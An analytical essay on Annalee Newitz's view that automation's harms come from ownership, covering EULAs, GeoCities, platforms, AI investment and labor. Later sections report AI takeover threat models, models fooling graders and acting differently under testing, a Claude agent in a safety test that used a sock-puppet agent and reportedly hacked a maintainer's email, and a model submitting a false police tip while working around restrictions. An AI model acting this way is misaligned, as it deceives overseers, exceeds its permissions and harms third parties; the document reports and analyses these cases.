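# Annalee Newitz on tech companies, labor and the politics of automation

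## Newitz's career and their early case against corporate control of products and platforms

Annalee Newitz (born 1969) is an American journalist and science fiction writer whose work on technology points to the ownership thesis, the view that the harm automation and AI do comes mainly from who owns and controls the machines. If so, the same machine would do less damage under a different owner, and improving it without changing who owns it might not help much. Newitz, who uses they/them pronouns, has argued parts of this thesis over two decades in a white paper, essays, newsletters, interviews and fiction, but the general statement of it here is a reconstruction, not their own wording.

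In *Robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics* (2025), an issue of their newsletter The Hypothesis, Newitz says the usual questions about AI, such as whether robots will take our jobs and how to make them obey, reflect the wishes of "an ownership class that wants to control laborers violently" and also to enjoy their care. The ownership class is roughly the people who own businesses and machines and so control other people's work. Those machines include large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. They also include platforms, online services such as social networks that many people depend on and whose owners set the rules. Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Several companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning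 AI that matches human ability across most mental tasks.

Newitz wrote a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley on monsters and capitalism in American popular culture, and wrote a syndicated weekly column called Techsploitation from 1999 to 2008. In 2004 and 2005 they worked as a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online. They later founded the science and science fiction site io9 and edited the technology site Gizmodo. The biography on their website also lists a monthly column in New Scientist. Their fiction, from the novel *Autonomous* (2017) to the novella *Automatic Noodle* (2025), often has robots as characters.

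### "Dangerous Terms"

In February 2005 the EFF published *Dangerous Terms*, a white paper in which Newitz (2005) attacked the end user license agreement, or EULA. A EULA is a take-it-or-leave-it contract that limits what buyers may do with a product, and they accept it by clicking "I Agree" or just by opening the product. In the accompanying press release, *New White Paper Outlines How Click-Through Agreements Erode Privacy, Fundamental Liberties*, Newitz called overbroad EULAs "one of the greatest threats to consumer rights" in the industry.

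The paper criticizes six kinds of contract terms: bans on publicly criticizing the product, consent to monitoring and automatic updates, bans on reverse-engineering, bans on using the product with other companies' tools, advance consent to any future changes to the contract, and disclaimers of liability.

The bans on criticism mostly concerned benchmarks, which measure a program's performance under controlled conditions. Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, told buyers that "the customer shall not disclose the results of any benchmark test" without its written approval. New York's attorney general sued the company over this and won in 2003. Microsoft and VMware continued to use nearly the same words. Newitz complained that Microsoft could publish comparisons between its own database products and open-source ones, while its license suggested that the open-source developers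 could not publish theirs.

Reverse-engineering means taking a program or device apart to see how it works. American courts had allowed it under copyright law when the purpose was to make a new product that worked with the old one. Intel's license forbade it anyway: "You may not reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble the Software." Claria, an advertising company that paid to have its pop-up software bundled with the file-sharing program Kazaa, had users agree not to use, or encourage others to use, "any unauthorized means for the removal" of that software. Newitz pointed out that, read literally, this meant you broke the contract if you told a friend about a removal tool.

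Pinnacle required buyers of its video-editing program to accept automatic downloads that "may impair the Software" and any other program that depended on it. Apple treated continued use of the iTunes store as consent to terms it had not written yet. Newitz compares liability for software with liability for a microwave oven. If the oven burns you, a large body of law gives you a claim against the manufacturer. But Microsoft's license for Windows XP ruled out damages beyond any refund Microsoft chose to give, and its limited warranty lasted 90 days.

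Newitz uses these complaints to argue that the companies were "changing laws without going through any kind of legislative process". Each EULA is in theory a private deal between one company and one customer, but nobody negotiates it, many buyers cannot see it until they have paid, and almost every computer user has faced the same terms at some point. Newitz writes that such terms are "more like legal mandates than consumer choices". They also tend to contradict existing law. The licenses prohibited reverse-engineering that courts had allowed, and they freed manufacturers from the responsibility for faults that product liability law imposed.

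This is a small example of the ownership thesis. A company chose to make buyers keep quiet about how slow its program is, and it could choose otherwise, since nothing in the program's code requires this.

In TechNewsWorld's *Consumers Should Read Before Clicking 'I Accept'*, Jason Epstein, a Nashville lawyer, made the obvious objection that most such terms are enforceable and that people also sign paper contracts every day without reading them. This seems sound as contract law, but it helps Newitz's main argument more than it hurts it, because terms that bind people who never read them do work like laws. It does weaken the paper's other suggestion, that these "dubious" contracts may not bind anyone. Newitz conceded that several courts had upheld them, including a federal appeals court in 1996.

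### Two lawsuits

According to the EFF, the paper appeared one day before the game company Blizzard Entertainment was due to file its brief in an appeal that would test the limits of EULAs. The EFF, Newitz's employer, was co-counsel for the other side and so had a stake in the case. Blizzard's customers could play each other over the internet through its free service, Battle.net, which had nearly 12 million active users. Some players, frustrated with the service, wrote a free substitute called BnetD. They logged the traffic between the games and Blizzard's servers to reverse-engineer the protocol, the set of messages that the two exchanged. The lead developers had all clicked "I Agree" on a license that prohibited reverse-engineering.

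Blizzard won on every point in *Davidson & Associates v. Jung*. Judge Smith (2005), writing for the Eighth Circuit on September 1, 2005, held that federal copyright law did not override the license and that the developers had "expressly relinquished their rights to reverse engineer". Smith quoted an earlier judge's view that people can contract away such rights "if the contract is freely negotiated". The developers had not negotiated the license, and their only alternative to accepting it was to return the games within 30 days for a refund. In *Bnetd reverse engineering ruling may stifle innovation*, Ross Combs, one of the three developers, pointed to the same phrase when describing the harm the ruling would do to people who make add-ons and replacement parts.

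The ruling confirms Newitz's description of what EULAs do, but it disappoints the hope that courts would stop them. The case is an imperfect test, though, because Smith also found that the developers had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 statute against bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Blizzard's servers checked that each player had a valid and unique key from a purchased copy. BnetD accepted any key, so pirated games ran on it. Congress passed that statute, whereas Blizzard wrote the license, and the developers might well have lost under the statute even if there had been no license.

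The other suit was about when buyers see the terms. In 2003 a Californian, Cathy Baker, sued Microsoft, Symantec and several retailers because, as Out-Law's *Consumer lawsuit attacks click-wrap software licenses* reported, customers could not read the license until it was too late to return the software. Newitz counts the case among the successes because the companies settled and agreed to let people read the licenses before buying. By the paper's own argument this should not count for much, since someone who reads a license in the shop still cannot change its terms. Reading it early would help if a rival offered better terms, but Newitz's examples suggest that rivals mostly used the same ones.

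### The GeoCities boycott

Newitz's best example of users beating an owner dates from 1999. Yahoo paid about $3 billion that year for GeoCities, which hosted personal websites for free, and posted new terms of service on June 25. The clause printed in The Irish Times' *Yahoo surrenders to its homesteaders* gave Yahoo a "royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable" license to use, modify and distribute members' work. The white paper overstates this when it says all content would belong exclusively to Yahoo, because a license is less than ownership. Still, members could never withdraw the license, and they had to accept it before they could even delete their own pages.

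About 4.2 million people had GeoCities accounts. *The haunting of GeoCities and the politics of access control* (Reynolds and Hallinan, 2021) describes how members stripped the color and content from their homepages and put up excerpts from the offending terms, in a protest the members called the Haunting. Late on June 30, Yahoo posted new terms that disclaimed ownership. Jim Townsend, a boycott leader, told InternetNews in *Yahoo! Revises GeoCities Terms; Many Call for More* (1999) that this was only a good first step, since people still had to agree to the new rules before they could log in and delete anything. Yahoo later admitted in an open letter that it had made a mistake, and the organizers announced "It's Over!", according to Deseret News' *The moral of Yahoo feud*.

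Yahoo's GeoCities contract lasted only five days, which is awkward for Newitz's comparison of click-through contracts to laws. GeoCities was worth buying because of the pages its members had made, and those members paid nothing for the service and could take their pages to another host. Yahoo's Tim Brady said at the time, in the Los Angeles Times article *Yahoo to Own GeoCities Content, Riling Members*, that "users would absolutely flee" if the company abused the content. David Bollier made the general point in The American Prospect that a business which depends on a happy community has to come to terms with it. The BnetD developers had no such leverage over Blizzard, which had already sold them the games. How much harm an owner can do therefore seems to depend on how easily people can leave, and the ownership thesis needs that as an added condition.

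The users' victory was also limited, since they won better terms but no say in whether GeoCities would stay open. Reynolds and Hallinan credit the boycott with setting enduring standards for terms of service that left creators with more rights, but a footnote in Newitz's paper gives evidence against this. By 2004, the social network Orkut was claiming a "perpetual, irrevocable right" to copy and distribute whatever its members posted. Yahoo still owned GeoCities and shut it down in October 2009, telling the Los Angeles Times that this was part of an effort "to prioritize our portfolio of products and services" (*GeoCities' time has expired, Yahoo closing the site today*, 2009).

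### From products to platforms

At the end of *Dangerous Terms*, Newitz predicted that companies offering services of this kind would write terms of service that forbade certain topics, gave the companies ownership of the data customers stored, and extended from the network to people's private computers. Fourteen years later, Newitz focused less on the contract and more on the business behind it.

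For *A Better Internet Is Waiting for Us*, an essay published in The New York Times in November 2019, Newitz interviewed designers, writers and scholars about what might come after social media. The designer Erika Hall told Newitz that it was possible to build safer online spaces, much as we know how to build safer streets, but that Facebook and Twitter "make money through outrage and deception", which hold the attention that sells advertising. The novelist John Scalzi wanted profiles that block everyone at first, so that people would let in only what they chose. Safiya Umoja Noble, who studies bias in algorithms, proposed "slow media", where a post might wait a week while human moderators reviewed it. Newitz notes that nobody can make advertising money from a system that blocks everyone by default, and Noble called slow media "a completely different business model". Both proposals would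 need a company that makes money in some other way, or something that isn't a company. Newitz concludes that people must stop handing responsibility for public space to "corporations and algorithms".

Newitz's argument against algorithms is weaker. Newitz had Janelle Shane, who makes comic art with AI, prompt GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, with the terms of service of the virtual world Second Life. GPT-2 produced rules about "detachable drones" and a "child virus". Newitz took this near-nonsense as a sign that media run by algorithms must fail, but it reflected the limits of a 2019 model, and LLMs can now write a coherent code of conduct. Newitz also argued that even miraculously intelligent algorithms would not solve the problem as long as people kept thinking of social media in the wrong terms. That argument still holds because it does not depend on the algorithms working badly.

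Newitz's remedy became more definite in November 2022, as users left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. In *The singularity is officially over* (2022), an issue of The Hypothesis that also forecasts that AI will enrich a few people, Newitz wrote that "a public square should not be a for-profit enterprise". They hoped for a social network run like NPR, PBS or Canada's CBC, which are funded partly by donations and partly by government. Failing that, Newitz suggested, a nonprofit like Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, could take over Twitter. In an EFF podcast interview in about 2023, they again imagined a future with publicly owned social media and no more "despots controlling our speech".

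Newitz does not call for antitrust action, meaning lawsuits or laws to break up or restrain dominant companies, in any of these texts. In the white paper, Newitz complains that bans on reverse-engineering hurt competition, but the proposed remedies are consumer protection law, copyright law, boycotts and publicity. Breaking up a platform would leave several owners who all still need to sell attention. In an interview with Laczó (2022), *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?*, Ben Tarnoff, the author of *Internet for the People*, argues outright that the push against monopolies is not enough. Newitz does not go that far, and the GeoCities story is a reason not to dismiss competition, because those users won by having somewhere else to go. Newitz also warns in the 2019 essay against losing digital public spaces to state manipulation, but does not explain how a network that governments partly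 fund would avoid it.

Newitz joined Mastodon that November. No single company owns Mastodon, which is a network of independently run servers that each have their own users and rules and communicate through a common protocol. BnetD was a little like this, since anyone could run a server and decide who got in. Newitz reported that Mastodon had the same problems as Twitter in worse form, naming Nazis, propaganda and the lack of moderation tools, and credited the observation to Chanda Prescod-Weinstein and others. If Twitter's owners had been the main cause of the abuse there, Mastodon should have had less.

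Newitz attributed Mastodon's troubles to its size. Twitter had employed more than 7,000 people and used 5,000 contractors, and Newitz thought that Mastodon would have to become a much bigger organization or give way to something else. Funding figures support this explanation. Mastodon raised €326,000 in 2022, while its competitor Bluesky had raised $36 million by the time of *Bluesky, the Fediverse, and the future of social media*. Noema's *The Great Decentralization* adds that communities take on new problems of governance when they write their own rules without a central safety team. Mastodon therefore shows what happens when a network has neither a corporate owner nor a payroll like Twitter's. A network modeled on PBS would keep a payroll, so Mastodon's troubles are not direct evidence against it.

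Staff alone cannot solve the problem either. Twitter had thousands of employees, yet Newitz remembered mobs of strangers who shouted slurs at them over their articles, and "ten more opportunities for strangers to hurt and shame you" for every good conversation. Those strangers were other users. An owner has considerable power over them because it can reward, ignore or remove them, but a public network would have the same users.

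## AI investment as a political choice, and the objection that some dangers come from the machines

In the November 2022 newsletter that called for a public replacement for Twitter, Newitz reprinted part of their New Scientist column from the week before. It discussed the singularity, a hypothetical event in which self-aware computers drive technology forward so fast that it transforms humanity. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described the idea in the 1990s, once told Newitz that living through it would be like seeing new mountains rise on the horizon. Newitz no longer found the singularity a helpful way to think about the future and preferred *The Peripheral*, a television version of William Gibson's 2014 novel. In the story, a series of man-made disasters called the Jackpot has wrecked the planet, and the rich survivors send data back in time and set up corporations in our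 present, mostly to amuse themselves.

Newitz predicted from this that AI "will not usher in a new phase of existence" and will instead make "a small number of pseudo-monarchs very rich" while everyone else struggles over shrinking resources. In the column, as excerpted in The Hypothesis, they based this prediction on a television series, so the excerpt shows what Newitz feared but gives little reason to expect it. Newitz also treated the two outcomes as alternatives, but AI could change life as much as Vinge expected and still belong to a few people.

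The column had also linked cyberpunk, the genre of corporate dystopias Gibson helped found, with "20th-century technocracy". Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science fiction writer, objected on Twitter. He said technocrats were more like the heroes of Golden Age science fiction, men of the military-industrial complex whose goals were the opposite of those of cyberpunk's antiheroes. Newitz agreed and said they should have written something like "techno-oligarchy" or "anarcho-capitalism".

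This distinction mattered because Newitz's complaint was about wealth, which is the source of oligarchs' power, while technocrats' power comes from expertise. The two replacement terms also differ. Oligarchs can rule through a state, which voters might take back, but anarcho-capitalists want private business to replace the state, which would leave nothing to vote on. Newitz's later remarks only make sense if elections still matter, so "techno-oligarchy" fits them better.

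### Who decides where the money goes

Newitz made the argument more fully in *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, a 2026 podcast interview from San Francisco's public broadcaster, KQED. They told the hosts, Alexis Madrigal and the novelist Robin Sloan, that "all of the money going into this technology is a political choice".

Newitz said San Francisco's booms have always depended on "proto-oligarchs of industry", from the railway tycoons of the 19th century to Peter Thiel and Sam Altman now, who pour money into the city with little or no concern for the public good. So much money has gone into LLMs that companies put them into every product and service, including where people don't want them and where they get in the way of work. Newitz's argument also assumes, mostly without saying so, that voters never agreed to any of this.

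Madrigal said that many people in the field think humans are bad at figuring things out, and expect an answer to "what is a human?" to emerge once a machine has taken in everything humans ever made. Newitz called this "a way of avoiding democracy, avoiding voting" and a symptom of a culture moving toward authoritarianism, where one central entity works everything out and decides for everyone. The remedy is therefore political, and people who want working public transit, or freedom for trans people, have to say so "at the voting booth" and "in the streets".

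The best evidence for the first step comes from *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the concentration of power in big technology companies. In 2023, challengers such as OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Stability AI and Inflection AI looked as though they might disrupt the market. Two years later AI Now counted six key players: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Microsoft-backed OpenAI and Amazon-backed Anthropic. New companies could enter, but they had to rent cloud computing from the large firms and reach customers through them. In Google's antitrust case, for example, the government proposed making the company sell its Chrome browser, and OpenAI offered to buy it. AI Now takes this as a sign that even the best-known AI startup needed a big company's route to the public.

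That is good evidence that few companies control the industry, though AI Now is an advocate and chose its examples accordingly. It fits less well with the idea that voters play no part. AI Now also complains that governments have given data centers tax exemptions worth billions of dollars, and it counts the court rulings that Google held illegal monopolies as major wins for the public. So elected governments were helping to pay for the boom and sometimes restraining it. Their involvement supports Newitz's phrase "political choice" better than the story about tycoons does, because a legislature can reverse a tax exemption.

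AI Now's history of the industry raises a problem for the ownership thesis, too. Around 2012, researchers found that giving existing algorithms more data and computing power greatly improved AI systems. The big technology companies already had both, and moved quickly to hire the people who could use them. So the concentration comes partly from how the technology works. A public agency or a cooperative that wanted to build a leading model would have to pay for the same data and computing power, and would probably become another large central institution.

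The step about machines replacing votes is the weakest. Newitz was answering Madrigal's general description of people in San Francisco, and neither named a government or company that had replaced a vote with a model's answer. The danger also isn't limited to private owners. A state that owned its models could use them to avoid consulting its citizens, and could do so more easily than a startup could. Newitz objects here to power that nobody can vote out, and public ownership would fix that only if the public actually controlled the owner.

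Newitz thought investment in AI was out of proportion, but did not want it to stop. They had heard that Anthropic's products help software developers, and compared such a tool to a calculator arriving in the 19th century. They suggested spending some of the money on public transit, on university research into how LLMs affect people, or on a smart grid, an electricity network that uses software to balance supply and demand. Newitz pointed out that a smart grid "actually is AI". They also thought it absurd that companies that say they are building something like humans don't consult the humanities.

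Newitz's estimate of the money that could be redirected was rough: "I think $200 billion" had gone into AI in San Francisco alone over six years. Madrigal added that this was about half the world total. Neither gave a source, and AI Now's figures for early 2025 can't confirm the estimate. AI Now reported valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI and $61.5 billion for Anthropic, but a valuation is the price of a whole company, not the amount investors have paid in. It also reported that OpenAI lost $5 billion in a year and that Anthropic burned through $5.6 billion. The $200 billion is best treated as a guess. It can also only mean money invested in companies based in San Francisco, since much of what they spend goes to data centers elsewhere, as Newitz emphasized in the same interview.

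In an August issue of The Hypothesis (2026), Newitz described an article they had written for COYOTE about giving Bay Area transit as much money as investors had given AI. They called it a thought experiment and said they knew of no practical way to persuade venture capitalists to buy buses. Investors fund AI companies because they hope to profit, and a subway rarely offers that chance. To move the money to transit, a government would have to tax or borrow it. Newitz's comparison shows what the region goes without, but they did not propose a tax in the interview.

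### "Sentence completion"

Newitz told KQED that the investors make political choices, while the technology itself "is just going along doing sentence completion or whatever". Newitz cited the linguist Emily Bender's description of an LLM as a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings together likely words without understanding them. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who joined Newitz at the launch of *Automatic Noodle*, made a similar argument in Scientific American, comparing LLMs to "enormous Magic 8 Balls".

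This roughly describes the procedure, but choosing likely words doesn't obviously limit what the text can contain, and a mathematical proof is also text. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. Sloan (2026), who had interviewed Newitz a few months earlier, picked out one line on his blog as the signature of the new era: "The Riemann Hypothesis is proven, but not yet understood."

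No one had written that proof before, so the AI could not have been parroting it. We can't tell from the proof alone how much of the credit belongs to the AI and how much to Alpöge, but it was not an isolated case. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. "Sentence completion" has failed as a reason to think the machines can't do much. Whether they understand any of this is a separate question, and Bender and Hanna could still deny that they do.

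Newitz also played LLMs down by asking whether they handle language so easily because language is "no big deal" and something else makes humans special. To account for these results, Newitz would have to say the same of mathematics. Sloan had warned Newitz about this kind of retreat in the interview. In his novel *Sourdough*, he made a point of robot arms that could not crack an egg, and a company in Palo Alto now had arms that could.

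Newitz's argument about investment doesn't depend on AI being weak. If anything, it matters more who controls a system that can prove theorems than who controls a Magic 8 Ball. Their objection to asking machines what people want also holds for capable machines, but one of their reasons for it, that a model "distorts what we mean", does not. A better model might distort very little, and might even predict a referendum to within a point. It still could not replace the referendum, because a forecast of people's opinions doesn't give them the power that voting does to remove those in charge.

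Two other ideas are less convincing. In the interview, Newitz compared the object of San Francisco's investment to a tulip, referring to the Dutch bulbs that speculators once bid up to absurd prices. Investors may still be overpaying for AI companies, but the technology works. The 2022 forecast that AI would not begin a new phase of existence looks much less likely to prove right than the one about pseudo-monarchs.

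### Machines that pursue the wrong goals

More capable machines also allow a different objection, that an AI system can be dangerous because of the goals it learned in training, no matter who owns it. Paul Christiano made this case in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

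Christiano told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. These estimates are one expert's judgment. Sloan also thinks the dangers of AI improving itself are real and urgent, but expects humanity to get through the next few years.

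The reasoning behind the warning matters more here than the odds. Developers can't write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it by scoring its answers, and it learns whatever earns a high score. Often that means being helpful, but sometimes it means fooling the grader. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) retells Christiano's example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. According to Field, it also hacked the maintainer's email.

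People can catch an AI system hiding something as long as they are better at checking than it is at hiding. Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Testing in advance may not help enough either, because AI systems can, according to Christiano, notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior.

This reasoning applies whoever owns the system. A workers' cooperative that trained a model in the same way would have the same problem, and would not know how to solve it just because its intentions were good. In the introduction to his podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. An AI takeover would also dispossess the owners, since Newitz's pseudo-monarchs would hold shares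 in machines they no longer controlled.

Christiano also said that an AI system working against human control could "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A person on the street might not know whether the trouble came from the AI itself or from a government or technology company abusing it. This is a problem for anyone who explains AI's harms by looking at the owner, since people who already expected the company to be at fault would presumably be easier to fool.

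Newitz comes closest to answering this objection in the June 2025 issue of The Hypothesis, where they attribute several questions, including "Will AI/robots rise up and destroy us all?", to the wishes of an ownership class. That may be a fair account of why some people ask, but people can ask a question for bad reasons and still be right to worry. The account also doesn't describe Christiano very well. He sits on the board of a foundation tied to a leading AI company, but he is asking AI developers, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms for now, which someone who only wanted obedient labor would be unlikely to do.

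A better reply for a defender of the ownership thesis is that companies compete for customers and investment, so they train and release systems before they know how to control them. Newitz did not make this argument in the KQED interview. AI Now partly supports it, accusing AI companies of rushing inaccurate and insecure products to market in 2024 and of experimenting on the public with inadequately tested technology.

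Christiano's account also supports this reply. He told Patel the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. According to Constantin, he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. Fixing the security might take six to 12 months. He also thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on one. On this view, the danger depends heavily on the decisions of a few companies, much as Newitz would expect.

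They don't account for all of it, though. Christiano told the Toronto audience that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments sharply slowed development. And the pressure to hurry is only partly commercial. He wants security fixed first partly because a rival country could steal the models and race ahead while American companies slowed down for safety. Two state-owned laboratories in rival countries would be under just as much of that pressure. A different owner might take fewer risks, but only if it was not racing anyone, and it would still need a method of control that nobody has yet.

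### The false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident from the summer of 2026 helps separate the machine's part from the company's. On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then performing them. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out the form and indicated that it might have information about a murder listed on the site.

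The model had no such information. Nobody seems to have told it to contact the police, and Anthropic had nothing to gain from a fake murder tip, so the profit motive doesn't explain why the model sent one. A university running the same model on the same task could have got the same result. But this is a weak example of a machine with goals of its own. The model's job was to make up tasks and do them, and filling out a form is an obvious task on a page that has one, but it lacked the judgment to see that this form was different.

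Anthropic said most of the incidents it reported that week were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That seems to fit the Philadelphia case less well than another in the report, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. Fortune doesn't mention any restriction that the model worked around in Philadelphia.

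The rest was up to the company. Anthropic let the model act on randomly picked live websites and evidently had no safeguard that stopped it from submitting a form to the police. No source shows that commercial haste was the reason. A careful laboratory, whether public or commercial, might have used copies of the pages instead.

The police also complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months, according to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, citing TechCrunch, writes that Anthropic discovered the tip only after more than two months. If so, it told the police less than three weeks after finding out. Anthropic failed to watch what its own model was doing for most of the delay, and then decided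 when to tell the police.

The tip did little damage because the website had recorded it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only from Anthropic. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies, notified each agency and said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. Those changes address the model's part in the incident but would not have helped Anthropic find the tip sooner.

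## Automation and labor: who decides what happens to workers

In the June 2025 issue of The Hypothesis, Newitz rejected five questions about robots: whether they will rise up and destroy us, whether they will take our jobs, how we can make them obey us, when they will solve all our problems, and when they will do the jobs we don't want. Newitz compared these to questions that white people asked about Black people under Jim Crow (the segregation laws of the American South), that men asked about women during the campaign for women's suffrage, and that the US government now asks about immigrants. Newitz thought all five reflected the ownership class's wish for both control and care.

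People who ask both how to make a robot obey and when it will solve everyone's problems want a servant who is capable enough to rely on and weak enough to restrain, which is why the two questions keep turning up together. Newitz suggested that people who expected to live beside robots as neighbors might instead ask where robots will want to live and work, and how they will protect themselves from humans who ask the first two questions.

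The question about jobs fits this explanation worst, because "our jobs" is how an employee talks, while an owner would want to know how soon they can stop paying wages. The comparison with immigration suggests what Newitz may have meant. Workers who complain that immigrants take their jobs blame the immigrants instead of the employer who chose cheaper labor, which suits the employer. "Will robots take our jobs?" likewise leaves out the employer who buys the robot and dismisses the worker.

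That is a good reason to reword the question, but workers still need the answer. Students choosing a major and unions deciding what to bargain for both have to guess how much of the work machines will soon do. Gioino (2026) reported in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* that graduates in the fields most exposed to AI have been settling for lower-paid work in shops and restaurants. A forecast would have helped them, whatever the motives of the people who usually ask for one.

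### Selling thoughts

Newitz's fullest account of how AI relates to labor appeared in an earlier issue of the newsletter and begins with the word "intelligence". Newitz argued that AI developers assume they can measure intelligence objectively, and that what they measure gets a price because Silicon Valley funds them. Newitz traced this habit to IQ tests, which became popular in the 1910s and which institutions used to decide who was fit for work, schooling and even civil rights.

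Newitz then turned to a 1923 essay in which the Hungarian Marxist philosopher György Lukács described how workers under capitalism come to treat their abilities as objects they can own and sell, no longer as parts of their personality. Newitz applied this to knowledge workers, who have to think thoughts that are not their own, and said it was why a job can feel as though it is taking over your mind. Newitz calls this process commodification, or turning something such as thought or skill into a product with a price.

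Newitz then discussed ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, which companies built from work that people had written or drawn and no longer control. Newitz concluded that such a system is a model of a completely exploited knowledge worker, rather than of human intelligence in general. In Newitz's description, a corporation owns this worker's imagination and the worker gets no credit for the results.

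The first step in the argument is the weakest, since employers paid people to think long before anyone took an IQ test. Lukács's essay also covers workers in general, including factory hands, and doesn't single out knowledge workers. The step to AI does add something new, because an employer has to pay a salaried writer for each week of thinking, while a company that has trained a model on the writer's work can keep producing text without paying the writer at all. That makes Newitz's complaint stronger than the comparison with an exploited employee suggests, since an employer still needs the employee it exploits. But the complaint combines two grievances. A license fee for training data would settle the one about taking people's work without payment, but writers who received the fee could still lose their jobs to the model.

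Newitz had the main idea long before ChatGPT. In *Pretend We're Dead* (2006), Newitz read the monsters of American film and fiction as products of capitalism, and subtitled the chapter on mad doctors "Professional Middle-Class Jobs Make You Lose Your Mind". Newitz argued there that "mental labor…alienates workers from their own minds" (quoted in Moreman's 2010 review of the book). The examples start with Dr. Jekyll, and the argument doesn't involve AI.

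The book's chapter on robots covers only those that are people, or at least sentient. Their programming partly enslaves them, so it is unclear how far they consent to what they do, and Newitz compared them to humans who are not entirely free to decide the course of their own labor. In 2006, the professional who loses their mind and the robot that cannot refuse an order were separate figures, but the later newsletter combines them in a machine made out of professionals' thoughts. Moreman objected that Newitz chose examples to fit the theory and then generalized too far. The evidence is also limited because a horror film can show that people found office work frightening, but not how much harm it did them.

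Newitz drew on real workplaces when talking about their novel *Autonomous*, in which a company's drug makes people work harder. In Lit Hub's *Annalee Newitz is Imagining the Future of Work*, they described friends at startups and at Google, which served breakfast to those who came in early and dinner to those who stayed late. They said such perks were "all about just getting you to be at work all the time". The harm in this example comes from an employer, not a machine, deciding how much of people's lives should be spent at work and offering meals to keep them there.

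### Warehouses, columns and code

In June 2026 Amazon announced warehouse robots that workers can direct by voice, for use from 2027. Worthington (2026) opened the podcast interview *Robot Futures with Annalee Newitz* with this news, adding that Amazon promised new jobs alongside the robots and also planned to automate 75 percent of its operations. Amazon could do both, since a company can hire some technicians and still need fewer people per parcel.

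The account of Amazon was Worthington's, and Newitz did not discuss the company. But Newitz called debating rules and rights for AGI "a distraction from a conversation around worker rights", because people nearly always discuss AI in the context of a workplace, such as whether it may replace workers or how much workers should use it. Newitz wanted protections for workers and consumers, and rules on how LLMs use medical records, surveillance data and copyrighted material. The robots in *Automatic Noodle* are not allowed to join unions, but they love running a restaurant, and Newitz concluded from them, "There's nothing bad about work. The problem is when work is coercive."

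In a warehouse, this would mean asking whether workers can refuse the pace that the new system sets, which is a better question than how capable the robot is. The question is less relevant to the people Amazon no longer needs. Losing a job is a different harm from being unable to refuse an order, and a rule that lets workers refuse orders does little to prevent job losses unless it also makes replacing people harder or more expensive.

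In a New Scientist column of August 5, 2023, Newitz wrote about the threat to their own trade and to other creative workers whose livelihoods depend on what AI can now imitate. Two weeks later the magazine printed letters from Mckeown, Keyne and colleagues (2023), with the headline claim that no machine would ever replace Newitz. One reader wrote that Newitz's personality and opinions "shine through in every column", and that a Newitz-themed AI generator could never offer as much. The letter was kind, but editors, not readers, commission columns, and an editor with a smaller budget might accept a duller page. Readers would find out afterward. Another passage in the letters was about readers' own use of AI, which could write a legally perfect letter to the council or organize someone's finances, and in those cases the person using the machine also gets the benefit.

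On KQED, Newitz compared AI coding tools to a 19th-century calculator. They said they had heard "a lot of people crying" that they no longer had to do the things they had trained for, but still called the tools exciting. The comparison is also apt because, though Newitz did not mention it, a "computer" in the 19th century was a person who did sums for a living. A calculator would have saved that person hours of work, and the employer would have decided what to do with the time saved.

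### Ten workers and a better tool

A hypothetical example shows how much the decision about what happens to workers depends on ownership. Ten people each work 40 hours a week for $1,000 and together make 100 units, so labor costs $100 per unit. A new tool, assumed to be free, doubles what each person can make in an hour, but customers still want only 100 units.

If outside investors own the firm, they can dismiss five of the ten workers and keep the $5,000 a week they save. If the workers own it, they can instead halve their hours and still pay everyone $1,000 a week, because the firm sells as much as before at the same price. This is the strongest version of the ownership thesis, with the same tool and the same demand in both firms.

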